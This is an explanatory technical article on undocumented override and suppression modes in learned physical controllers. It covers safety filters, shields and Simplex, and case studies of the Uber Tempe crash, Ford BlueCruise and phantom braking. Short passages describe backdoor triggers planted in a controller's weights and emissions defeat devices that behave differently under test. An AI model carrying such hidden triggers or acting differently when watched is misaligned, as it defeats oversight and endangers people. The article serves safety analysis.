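# Undocumented override and suppression modes in learned controllers

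## Controllers, overrides and undocumented modes

A learned controller is a trained model whose output commands a physical system, such as a car, a drone, a robot arm or a chemical process. Other software or a person may replace, delay or withhold the model's command before it reaches the motors or brakes. Engineers build in many of these interventions on purpose, usually for safety, and describe them in manuals and test reports, but some are never documented. The model itself can also contain a hidden condition that changes its output, sometimes without anyone having put it there.

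The subject has no established name and no literature of its own. Researchers have learned about it through accident investigation, runtime safety, reinforcement learning (training by reward), backdoor detection, formal verification and certification. Each field has its own terms for much the same things.

### From sensor to actuator

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of learned robotics, describes a robot's work as a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. A model encodes the measurements and selects an action. Control software turns that action into commands, and actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry them out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. Training can produce one software stage of this loop or all of them, as when a single network maps camera images to motor commands.

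The proposed action is the command that the learned controller outputs, and the executed action is the command that the actuators receive. In the simplest design they are always equal. Timing alone often justifies putting a layer between the controller and the actuators. In the architecture that Gao and colleagues describe, the learned policy (the trained rule for choosing actions) proposes actions slowly, and a faster protective layer checks them. Each batch of proposed actions has an expiry time, and the layer withholds an expired batch unless the system revalidates it, so that a robot does not act on an outdated view of the room. People can also intervene. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, says that a safe design has to include the judgment of pilots and operators who may override a system in exceptional conditions.

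An override occurs when another component or a person replaces the proposed action. Suppression means withholding, delaying or limiting a response that the system would otherwise make. The two overlap, since a component that withholds a brake command in effect replaces it with "no braking".

Safety filters are the most studied source of overrides. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines a safety filter as a mechanism that checks a proposed action and switches to a backup policy when needed. The backup policy is a simpler, trusted controller, called a fallback controller. Other filters change the proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy the safety condition. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats choosing a plan and permitting a command to execute as separate decisions. It warns that this separation can fail when the filter and the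 planner use the same corrupted camera stream, because both can then make the same mistake.

*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, outlines a deployed system of this kind. A generative model produces trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is also based on AI and monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. So the component that overrides a learned controller may itself be learned, and the conditions under which it intervenes may then be as hard to determine by inspection as the behavior of the controller it monitors.

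### A mode as a rule

Four things define an override or suppression mode: the condition that switches it on (the guard condition), what it does to the command, how long it lasts, and what ends it. The guard condition may depend on the current inputs, their history, or the system's settings.

The word "guard" comes from the theory of hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) presents such a system as a graph. Each node is a mode with its own laws of motion, and each edge is a switch between modes with a guard attached. *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) defines guards as the state-dependent conditions that allow the system to pass from one discrete state to another. In that theory, a true guard permits a switch but does not force it, whereas control software usually starts the mode as soon as its guard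 becomes true.

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) states the rule most simply, for a shield, the paper's term for a formally verified safety filter. The learned controller proposes an input *u* while the system is in state *x*. If *u* is in the set of inputs known to be safe in *x*, the shield returns *u*. Otherwise it returns another input *u′* from that set, and the paper says that the shield has intervened. The guard is "*u* is not in the safe set".

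With a little more notation the same form covers modes that have a memory:

$$
a^{\text{exec}}_t =
\begin{cases}
a^{\text{prop}}_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\
E(a^{\text{prop}}_t, h_t) & \text{if } m_t = 1
\end{cases}
$$

Here $a^{\text{prop}}_t$ and $a^{\text{exec}}_t$ are the proposed and executed actions at time step *t*, $h_t$ is the history of inputs, commands and settings up to that step, and *E* is the effect. The flag $m_t$ changes from 0 to 1 when the guard becomes true and returns to 0 when the exit condition becomes true. For a shield without memory, the flag equals the guard, so the executed action equals the proposed one unless the guard is true. For a timed delay, the exit condition is a timer running out, and the mode may continue after the guard becomes false.

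A description that leaves out one of the four parts can mislead even if the rest is correct. Corsi and colleagues point out that their rule does not determine which safe input the shield should return. They pick the one closest to the original command and say that how best to choose is an open problem. Two shields with identical guards can therefore steer a vehicle differently, so knowing only when a shield intervenes is not enough to predict what the vehicle will do.

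### The warehouse vehicle

In a hypothetical example, a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse at 2 metres per second. Ten times a second, its learned controller outputs a brake command between 0 and 100 per cent of full braking. When the vehicle is heavily loaded and the floor is wet, the controller withholds the brake command for half a second. This happens on one trip in 10,000 and is undocumented.

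In the terms of the rule, the guard is "heavy load, wet floor, and braking has just become necessary". The effect is to set the brake to zero, the duration is half a second, and the exit is the end of that half second. Suppose that a piece of code between the network and the brakes applies the rule, and that a fallen box comes into view just after the start of the record:

| Time (s) | Mode | Proposed brake (%) | Executed brake (%) |
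|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | on | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | on | 45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | on | 50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | on | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | on | 70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | off | 80 | 80 |
| 0.7 | off | 80 | 80 |

The vehicle covers an extra metre before it starts to slow. Meanwhile, the proposed braking rises from 40 to 80 per cent, because each new measurement shows the box closer than the last. By withholding a command, the mode also changes what the network proposes next through the feedback loop, and the vehicle eventually brakes harder than the network first proposed.

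One trip in 10,000 sounds negligible. A fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day would meet the condition about once every five days.

### Where the guard can sit

In the table, the guard sits in code around the model. This is the easiest place to inspect for anyone who has the source code, because they can read an explicit rule and compare both commands in a log. The code may be a safety filter or a delay added to prevent false alarms. An Uber test vehicle had such a delay when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The network may not be at fault, and in this version of the warehouse example it outputs the brake command at the right moment.

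A guard can also be part of the training process. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied learning in which a supervisor or a constraint changes the agent's actions. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning with a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is *π*. They call the trained policy the "virtual" policy and the resulting behaviour the "empirical" policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the same situation as a causal diagram, in which the agent's decision affects the next state only through a second variable, the potentially overridden decision.

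Langlois and Everitt single out supervision that is present in training and absent in deployment, such as a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road. A policy should not learn to rely on such help. Suppose that during training a supervisor always applied the warehouse vehicle's brakes when the load was heavy and the floor wet. The network was never penalised for braking late in those conditions because the supervisor always braked first. Once deployed without the supervisor, the vehicle brakes late, although no line of its software delays the brake. To find the conditions that trigger the late braking, an investigator would need the records of when the supervisor stepped in. Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that acts during learning and "post-shielding" for one that acts on a finished controller. The same shield can serve in both phases, so finding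 it in one does not prove that it was present in the other.

Finally, the guard can sit in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. An attacker may have planted it as part of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen input pattern, the trigger, is present. Training can also produce a guard that nobody intended, for instance if the data held very few examples of heavy loads on wet floors.

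If the network itself produces the late braking, whether because a supervisor is absent or because of a trigger, the proposed brake in the table would be zero from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, just like the executed brake, and comparing the two columns would show no difference. Suppression then has to be measured against what the same network would have proposed with the same box in the same place and a dry floor.

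### Undocumented for whom

The deployment specification consists of the requirements, operating limits, manuals and safety case that state how the deployed system behaves. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An undocumented mode is an override or suppression mode whose guard condition or effect is missing from the specification given to those who rely on it. Because different people receive different documents, a mode can be documented for some of them and undocumented for others.

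The nearest established term is "hidden functionality", from software security. MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses defines it in *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", as functions that are undocumented, outside the specification, and not reachable in a way obvious to the product's users or administrators. Its listed causes include malicious code, developers' shortcuts and hidden games. One example is a wireless access point whose manual gives the web interface as the only way to configure it, although an undisclosed remote-login service runs by default. A narrower MITRE entry, *CWE-1242*, covers undocumented features and "chicken bits", hardware switches that let a manufacturer turn a feature off. Neither entry is about learned systems. The catalogue also mainly covers functions that an intruder could find and exploit, whereas a wet floor is enough to trigger the warehouse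 vehicle's delay.

For regulators, the closest precedent is vehicle emissions law, which dealt with conventional control software rather than learned controllers. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines an auxiliary emission control device as any design element that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter in order to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate part of the emission controls. The sensed condition is the guard, and the change to the emission controls is the effect. Such a device is not forbidden in itself. The Code's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* defines a "defeat device" as one that makes the controls less effective under conditions that can reasonably be expected. The older *Sec. 89.107-96 Defeat devices* (1996) describes a design that senses operation outside normal test conditions and then reduces emission control. An engineer who built a defeat device would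 know its guard exactly, but a regulator who sees the engine only under test would not.

The warehouse vehicle can have several such readers at once. The engineer who wrote the delay remembers it. The operator spaces vehicles using the manual's stopping distance, which is a metre too short for wet floors and heavy loads. The team that retrains the model may be in the worst position, because if it trains the next network to imitate logged commands, and the log holds executed actions, the network will learn the delay in its weights and deleting the code will no longer remove it.

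A gap in the specification also weakens the two main technical ways of checking a controller, because both start from a stated requirement. Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a scenario in which the system violates the requirement. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets the requirement for every input in a stated range. *Science of Safe AI* notes that learned components such as vision systems and neural network policies are difficult to verify formally. If the only requirement is "the vehicle stops before the obstacle", a search that never combines a wet floor with a full load will pass the vehicle, and so will a proof about the network alone if the delay is in the code next to it.

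### Three boundaries

Random faults are not modes, because the same situation, repeated, need not produce the same error. Gao and colleagues mention bit errors caused by low voltage, which can threaten a robot's task and may disable the policy and its safeguards together. Compression errors are harder to classify. Langlois and Everitt's action modifications include the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit limited hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. These errors are unintended, like faults, but the rounding is fixed, so the same input gives the same wrong command every time. If compression makes the warehouse network brake late whenever the load is heavy and the floor is wet, that late braking is a mode.

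An adversarial input is one that an attacker designs to make a model fail. Gao and colleagues distinguish it from a backdoor by when the attacker needs access, which is at run time for an adversarial input and during training for a backdoor. They report attacks in which a small printed or digital patch in the camera's view cut the task success of robot models by up to 100 per cent in simulation. Such a patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with, but if it works every time, it is hard to tell from a backdoor trigger. A sensible way to separate adversarial inputs from undocumented modes is to ask whether the pattern could occur in ordinary operation. A pattern that an attacker must compute, and that no warehouse would otherwise contain, is an adversarial input. If glare from a wet floor has the same effect, the controller has an undocumented mode.

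Degraded modes are usually documented, and machinery standards number them, so an operator who knows a machine's stop category can plan for it. Under IEC 60204-1, as Gao and colleagues summarise it, a category 0 stop cuts the power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop keeps the power on.

A mode named in the documents is still partly undocumented if they describe its guard too narrowly. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) analyses a common design called model predictive shielding. At each update, the filter tests whether the machine could follow its learned policy for one fixed interval and then switch safely to the backup. If the test fails, the filter suppresses the learned policy, even where carrying on a little longer would have been safe and would have reached a point from which the backup works. If a manual says only that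 such a filter intervenes "to prevent collisions", the operator doesn't know that it also stops the vehicle when no collision was coming. By the definition above, those extra interventions are undocumented, because their guard condition is missing from what the operator received.

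## Code around the network that withholds its commands

Engineers withhold braking commands mainly because perception software raises false alarms. If a camera network mistakes a shadow for a stopped car, it commands the car to brake when nothing is ahead, and the driver behind may not react in time. Engineers can make the software wait for more evidence before it brakes, or ignore some kinds of detection altogether. Both methods reduce false stops, but some necessary stops will come late or not at all.

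### The cost of braking for nothing

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 pickups and SUVs in the United States because their collision avoidance system could brake too early, which increases the risk of a crash. Hyundai's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026). It attributes the early braking to "conservatively tuned" software in the front camera. Over 18 months the company had received 376 reports, four of which described crashes in which a following vehicle ran into the back of the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner's complaint, but the fault was hard to reproduce, and the company first replicated it on 19 June. The filing does not mention a trained network, so it is unclear whether the part at fault was learned.

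NHTSA took a milder view of Tesla, closing its four-year investigation of 695,000 cars on 29 June 2026. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained that the car slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or Autopilot was on. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, and no collisions. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the tarmac, and the driver pressed the accelerator to cancel the slowdown. Some of the data was consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates to address the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the case did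 not establish that there was no defect.

The two outcomes probably differed because of how hard the cars braked. At the middle of both Tesla ranges, a car loses 15 mph in two seconds, an average deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Hyundai's fault was in an emergency system, and the company described sudden braking in its filing. If harder false braking does more harm, engineers have the most reason to delay the strongest commands, which are also the ones that matter most when the obstacle is real.

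### Waiting for a third detection

The simplest delay is a persistence filter, which lets a brake command through only after several detections in a row. Suppose that perception software checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 per cent of its frames. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Let *p* be that share of frames, *r* the probability that a false detection repeats in the next frame, and *k* the number of consecutive detections that the filter requires. The expected number of false activations per hour is then

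$$
N = 36{,}000 \; p\,(1-r)\,r^{\,k-1}
$$

An hour contains 36,000 frames. Runs of false detections begin at a rate of $p(1-r)$ per frame, and a fraction $r^{k-1}$ of those runs last at least *k* frames.

If each frame's error is independent of the last, *r* equals *p*. Acting on every detection would then cause 356 false activations an hour. Requiring three in a row cuts that ten-thousandfold, to 0.036 an hour, or one every 28 hours. The added delay seems small, since the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 45 mph travels four metres in that time.

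Real errors are seldom independent. A shadow or an overpass that fools the camera in one frame will usually fool it in the next, because the scene has barely changed. The table keeps the share of false frames at 1 per cent and changes only how often an error repeats:

| Chance that a false detection repeats | False activations per hour, acting on one detection | False activations per hour, acting on three |
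|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 356 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 180 | 45 |
| 80% | 72 | 46 |
| 95% | 18 | 16 |

When errors repeat 80 per cent of the time, the filter removes only about a third of the false activations. An engineer who assumed the errors were independent and cubed 0.01 would have expected a false activation rate more than a thousand times lower.

The delay can also be much longer than 0.2 seconds, because the software sometimes misses real obstacles, and every miss sets the count back to zero. If it detects a real obstacle in each frame with probability *q*, independently from frame to frame, the average number of frames until three detections in a row is

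$$
\frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}
$$

In good light, with *q* at 0.9, the filter needs 3.7 frames on average, compared with 1.1 for a single detection. In poor light, with *q* at 0.5, it needs 14 frames compared with 2, which adds an average of 1.2 seconds. A manual that gave the delay as "0.2 seconds" would be about right in good light but would understate the average delay in poor light by a factor of six.

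### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the SUV with an experimental automated driving system and was testing it on public roads with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with the technical detail in a supporting document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

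ATG's software treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software began what ATG called "action suppression". It withheld the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. ATG told investigators it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres.

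If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and started to slow the SUV gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

ATG's engineers wrote this rule, and no network learned it. NTSB describes how the perception software combined lidar (laser ranging), radar and camera data to classify objects, but not whether ATG had trained it, so the records do not establish that a learned part was at fault. The SUV's log gives this sequence:

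| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static, not in the SUV's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, then moving along the next lane |
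| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. ATG had not designed it to consider people who cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed motion, but only while it continually classified the person as a pedestrian. That requirement worked much like a persistence filter, and the software never met it because it kept changing the woman's label. Each new label also made the software discard her tracking history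 and restart its prediction from a single position.

### What the suppressed second cost

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how far the SUV travelled during the suppressed second, assuming that its speed changed evenly between log entries and treating the woman as a fixed point, although she was walking. About 22.3 metres remained when the suppression began. The SUV then slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, because the software had already planned to slow for a right turn at the next junction, and covered about 18.7 metres. About 3.6 metres remained when the suppression ended.

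A vehicle at speed *v* that must stop within a distance *d* needs a constant deceleration of $v^2/2d$. When the suppression began, the SUV needed 8.4 m/s², which was more than the software allowed but slightly less than the 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², that the SUV could deliver on that road according to the Tempe police. One second later, the required deceleration was about 46 m/s², five times what the SUV could deliver.

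The next table gives estimated impact speeds under different braking rules, ignoring the gentle slowing already under way. Estimates without a jerk limit assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do.

| Braking | Begins before impact (s) | Impact speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | | 39 |
| 7 m/s² with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 1.2 | 35 |
| 7 m/s² with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 1.2 | 23 |
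| 9.0 m/s², no jerk limit | 1.2 | Stops 1.6 m short |
| 9.0 m/s², no jerk limit | 0.2 | 36 |

The jerk limit accounts for much of the difference. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², which is longer than the time left before impact.

Removing only the suppression would probably have changed little. The software also had a rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable, so 1.2 seconds before impact it would have sounded the alert and begun slowing gently. This would have given the operator an extra second of warning, but it is unclear what she could have done with it, since she had been looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before.

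Recognizing the woman earlier would have made more difference. By the same arithmetic, the SUV could have stopped within ATG's original limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software had then classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue along the next lane. ATG later replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking with more than 4 seconds left and avoided the collision.

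ATG shortened the action suppression delay, tested the effect, and then removed suppression entirely before resuming road testing in December 2018. The software now brakes hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe, and the jerk limit is 20 m/s³. ATG told NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with better prediction software, so this is weak evidence about whether the false alarms it had feared at 45 mph were real.

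NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone. Her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier.

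### Who knew about the suppression

ATG knew about the one-second delay, since it had designed it and explained it to investigators. In an emergency, ATG relied entirely on the operator to recognise the hazard and take control. She was supposed to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, not when the software had merely misjudged something. To do that, she needed to know that the SUV might do nothing for a second.

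It is less clear what operators were told. NTSB describes a training course of at least three weeks, with written and driving tests, in which they learned "about the system's limitations" and practised with dummies that stood in for jaywalking pedestrians. The description does not list those limitations. NTSB also concluded that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor in the crash. She may or may not have learned about the one-second suppression in class, so calling the mode undocumented for her would go beyond this evidence, although the system certainly did not announce the mode when it began.

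ATG also had little formal documentation in which the mode could have been described. It had no formal safety plan at the time and no standard operating procedure that assigned responsibility for assessing risk. Arizona did not ask for a safety plan. The state required a written statement only from companies testing without anyone in the vehicle, and ATG, which had an operator on board, sent none. The statement would have covered compliance with vehicle standards and licensing, not how the software braked.

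### Two controllers and one set of brakes

The SUV had a second system that could have braked: Volvo's factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove but switched off automatically whenever ATG's system took control. The two companies told NTSB that this was because Volvo's and ATG's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems.

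Volvo simulated what its system would have done, varying the woman's walking speed and direction across 20 runs. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 runs the SUV missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. The SUV was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could prevent or soften a collision with a pedestrian. Even so, the result suggests that the fixed-point calculation above understates the benefit of early braking.

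Arbitration is the rule that decides which of several commands reaches the brakes. The crudest form is to switch one controller off, which is also a suppression mode. The guard condition is that ATG's system is in control, and the effect is to withhold any braking from Volvo's system.

Another simple rule is to follow whichever controller commands more braking. The vehicle then fails to brake only if both controllers miss the obstacle, but it brakes unnecessarily whenever either raises a false alarm. Requiring both to agree before braking reduces unnecessary braking, but the vehicle then fails to brake if either controller misses the obstacle.

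A fixed priority has a hidden risk. If the brake module had always followed ATG's command when it conflicted with Volvo's, it could have treated ATG's one-second suppression of emergency braking as an instruction not to brake hard. ATG's suppression would then have extended to Volvo's brakes. The module needs to distinguish a command not to brake from the absence of a command.

Steering complicates the choice further. At 1.5 seconds before impact, ATG's software planned to steer to the right of the woman, and in Volvo's simulation the emergency brakes came on a tenth of a second later. Braking and turning both use the tyres' limited grip, so each system's response could have made the other's less effective.

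After the crash, ATG moved its radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking active during automated driving. The two companies also agreed on priorities for when both systems command emergency braking. NTSB reports only that the choice "depends on the circumstances". Those circumstances are a guard condition, and anyone who does not know them cannot predict which system will control the brakes. Safety filters fix the priority in advance by letting the checking component override the controller.

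### Ford's speed threshold

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed on mapped highways while the driver watches the road, in some places with hands off the wheel. It controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car for vehicles ahead. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) instead reports a threshold of 62 mph, above which the system is designed not to respond to stationary objects at all.

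Ford's reason was again to avoid false alarms. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking at highway speed endangers the traffic behind. Ford told investigators it believed its handling of this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry.

The guard depends on history as well as speed, because Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. The rule covers a car that broke down before it came into view, but not one that the sensors tracked as it braked to a halt. At 70 mph, a driver could watch the system slow for a queue of traffic many times without learning that it would ignore a stranded car.

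Ford's manual has a general warning that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but NTSB found no statement in it that above 65 mph the system will not slow for stationary vehicles. For anyone relying on the manual, this is an undocumented mode, and the evidence for calling it one is much stronger than in the Tempe case. It results from a speed rule that Ford chose rather than from anything a network learned.

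The manual may also have given owners too much confidence in the emergency brakes, a separate system. According to the manual, they detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. Ford told NTSB that at high speed and at night, it would not expect such systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it.

NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving BlueCruise and a related Ford system. It found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Drivers often wrote that they had not expected this and had to brake hard themselves. Some of these cases may have had other causes, such as poor light or speeds below the threshold. NHTSA upgraded its investigation in January 2025 and was still asking Ford for data that June (*Information Request ID EA25001-01*, 2025).

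The investigation began with two fatal crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. The cars were travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia, both above either version of the threshold. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In each case another car had swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before, which may have left the Ford's sensors little time to detect it.

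NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the posted 45 mph limit in a work zone. At 45 mph, the cruise control's threshold would not have applied. NTSB also listed the automation's failure to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause in San Antonio. Ford told WardsAuto that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and that alcohol had played a part in both crashes. In San Antonio, however, the driver NTSB found to be impaired was in the stationary car.

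## Safety filters that replace the controller's action

ATG's software withheld braking for a fixed period of one second, and Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above a fixed speed. A safety filter instead uses a model of the machine to predict what the controller's proposed action would lead to. The main designs are Simplex, shields and control barrier functions. With any of these, engineers have to work out how late the filter can override the controller and still be in time.

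### The last moment to override

Suppose the warehouse vehicle is heading for a fallen box at speed *v*. Its brakes respond after a delay *τ* and then slow it at a constant rate *b*, so it travels $v\tau$ before the brakes respond and $v^2/2b$ while they act. The filter checks the proposed action every *T* seconds, and the vehicle travels a further $vT$ between checks. If the vehicle is already at its top speed, the filter must override as soon as the distance to the box is no more than

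$$
D = v(\tau + T) + \frac{v^2}{2b}
$$

The table gives this distance for a filter that checks ten times a second. The figures are illustrative.

| Case | Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Brake delay (s) | Override distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Wet floor | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Slower brakes | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Faster vehicle | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.15 |

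If engineers set the filter to 1.6 metres and the floor is wet, the filter will intervene as designed, but the vehicle will still hit the box at 1.3 to 1.4 m/s.

### Simplex

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to learned controllers. A decision module sits between an unverified main controller and a simple, verified fallback controller. At each step, the module predicts the state that the main controller's proposed action would produce. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe starting from that state, the module allows the action. Otherwise it switches to the fallback. In the warehouse, the fallback is full braking and the module switches at 1.6 metres.

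Phan and colleagues tested their version on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, steered by a neural network. At top speed, the module switches if the rover would come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle in the next tenth of a second. That distance consists of 0.2 metres for braking, 0.2 metres as a safety margin, and 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two distance sensors.

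A fallback that recovers from few states forces the module to switch early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, therefore gave a wheeled robot two fallbacks, a slow one that recovers from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. In simulation, having both let the main controller drift only slightly farther from its path before the module switched, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.41 metres with the slow fallback alone and 0.39 metres with the fast one alone.

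### Shields

A shield makes a new decision at every step about whether to override the controller, and it needs no separate fallback controller. Corsi and colleagues compute before deployment which commands are safe in each state. They divide the states and commands into a grid and conservatively estimate where each command could lead under any disturbance in their model. A command is safe if every possible result is a state that still has a safe command. They call a shield minimally intervening if it overrides only when some disturbance could otherwise push the system out of the region the shield protects.

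Suppose the warehouse vehicle is 1.1 metres from the box and moving towards it at 2 m/s, ignoring the brake delay. If it held its speed for another tenth of a second, it would be 0.9 metres away and need 1 metre to stop, so the shield blocks that command. Half braking would leave it 0.905 metres away and needing 0.903 metres to stop, so the shield allows it. A Simplex module would have applied the brakes fully.

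Corsi and colleagues designed their shields for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They prepare a shield for each possible obstacle in advance, which takes minutes, and combine the relevant ones during operation. The shields kept the robot safe in every experiment, as the method guarantees if the model is right. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new one but still slow for a vehicle that must react within a tenth of a second.

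### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, *h*, gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the warehouse vehicle, again ignoring the brake delay, *h* can be the distance left over after an emergency stop: $h = d - v^2/2b$, where *d* is the distance to the box. The filter allows *h* to fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the standard optimisation problem, which in the notation used here is

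$$
a^{\text{exec}} = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\min}\; \lVert a - a^{\text{prop}} \rVert^2
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,a) \ge -\alpha(h(x))
$$

- $a^{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action, $a^{\text{exec}}$ is the executed action, and *A* is the set of commands that the actuators can carry out.
- $\lVert a - a^{\text{prop}} \rVert^2$ is the squared difference between a candidate command *a* and the proposed one, which the filter makes as small as possible.
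- *x* is the current state, and $f(x,a)$ is the model's prediction of how fast the state will change under command *a*.
- $\nabla h(x)$ is the gradient of *h*, so the left side of the constraint is the rate at which *h* will change.
- *α* is an increasing function that is zero at zero. It sets how fast *h* may fall.

If *α* simply multiplies *h* by a constant, the constraint for the warehouse vehicle becomes a limit on its acceleration:

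$$
a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)
$$

The next table gives the least braking the filter accepts when the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s, for two values of the constant.

| Distance to box (m) | *h* (m) | Least braking, *α* = 1 per second | Least braking, *α* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | None | None |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% | None |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

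Both settings protect the same safe set, yet with the lower value the vehicle starts to brake a metre earlier.

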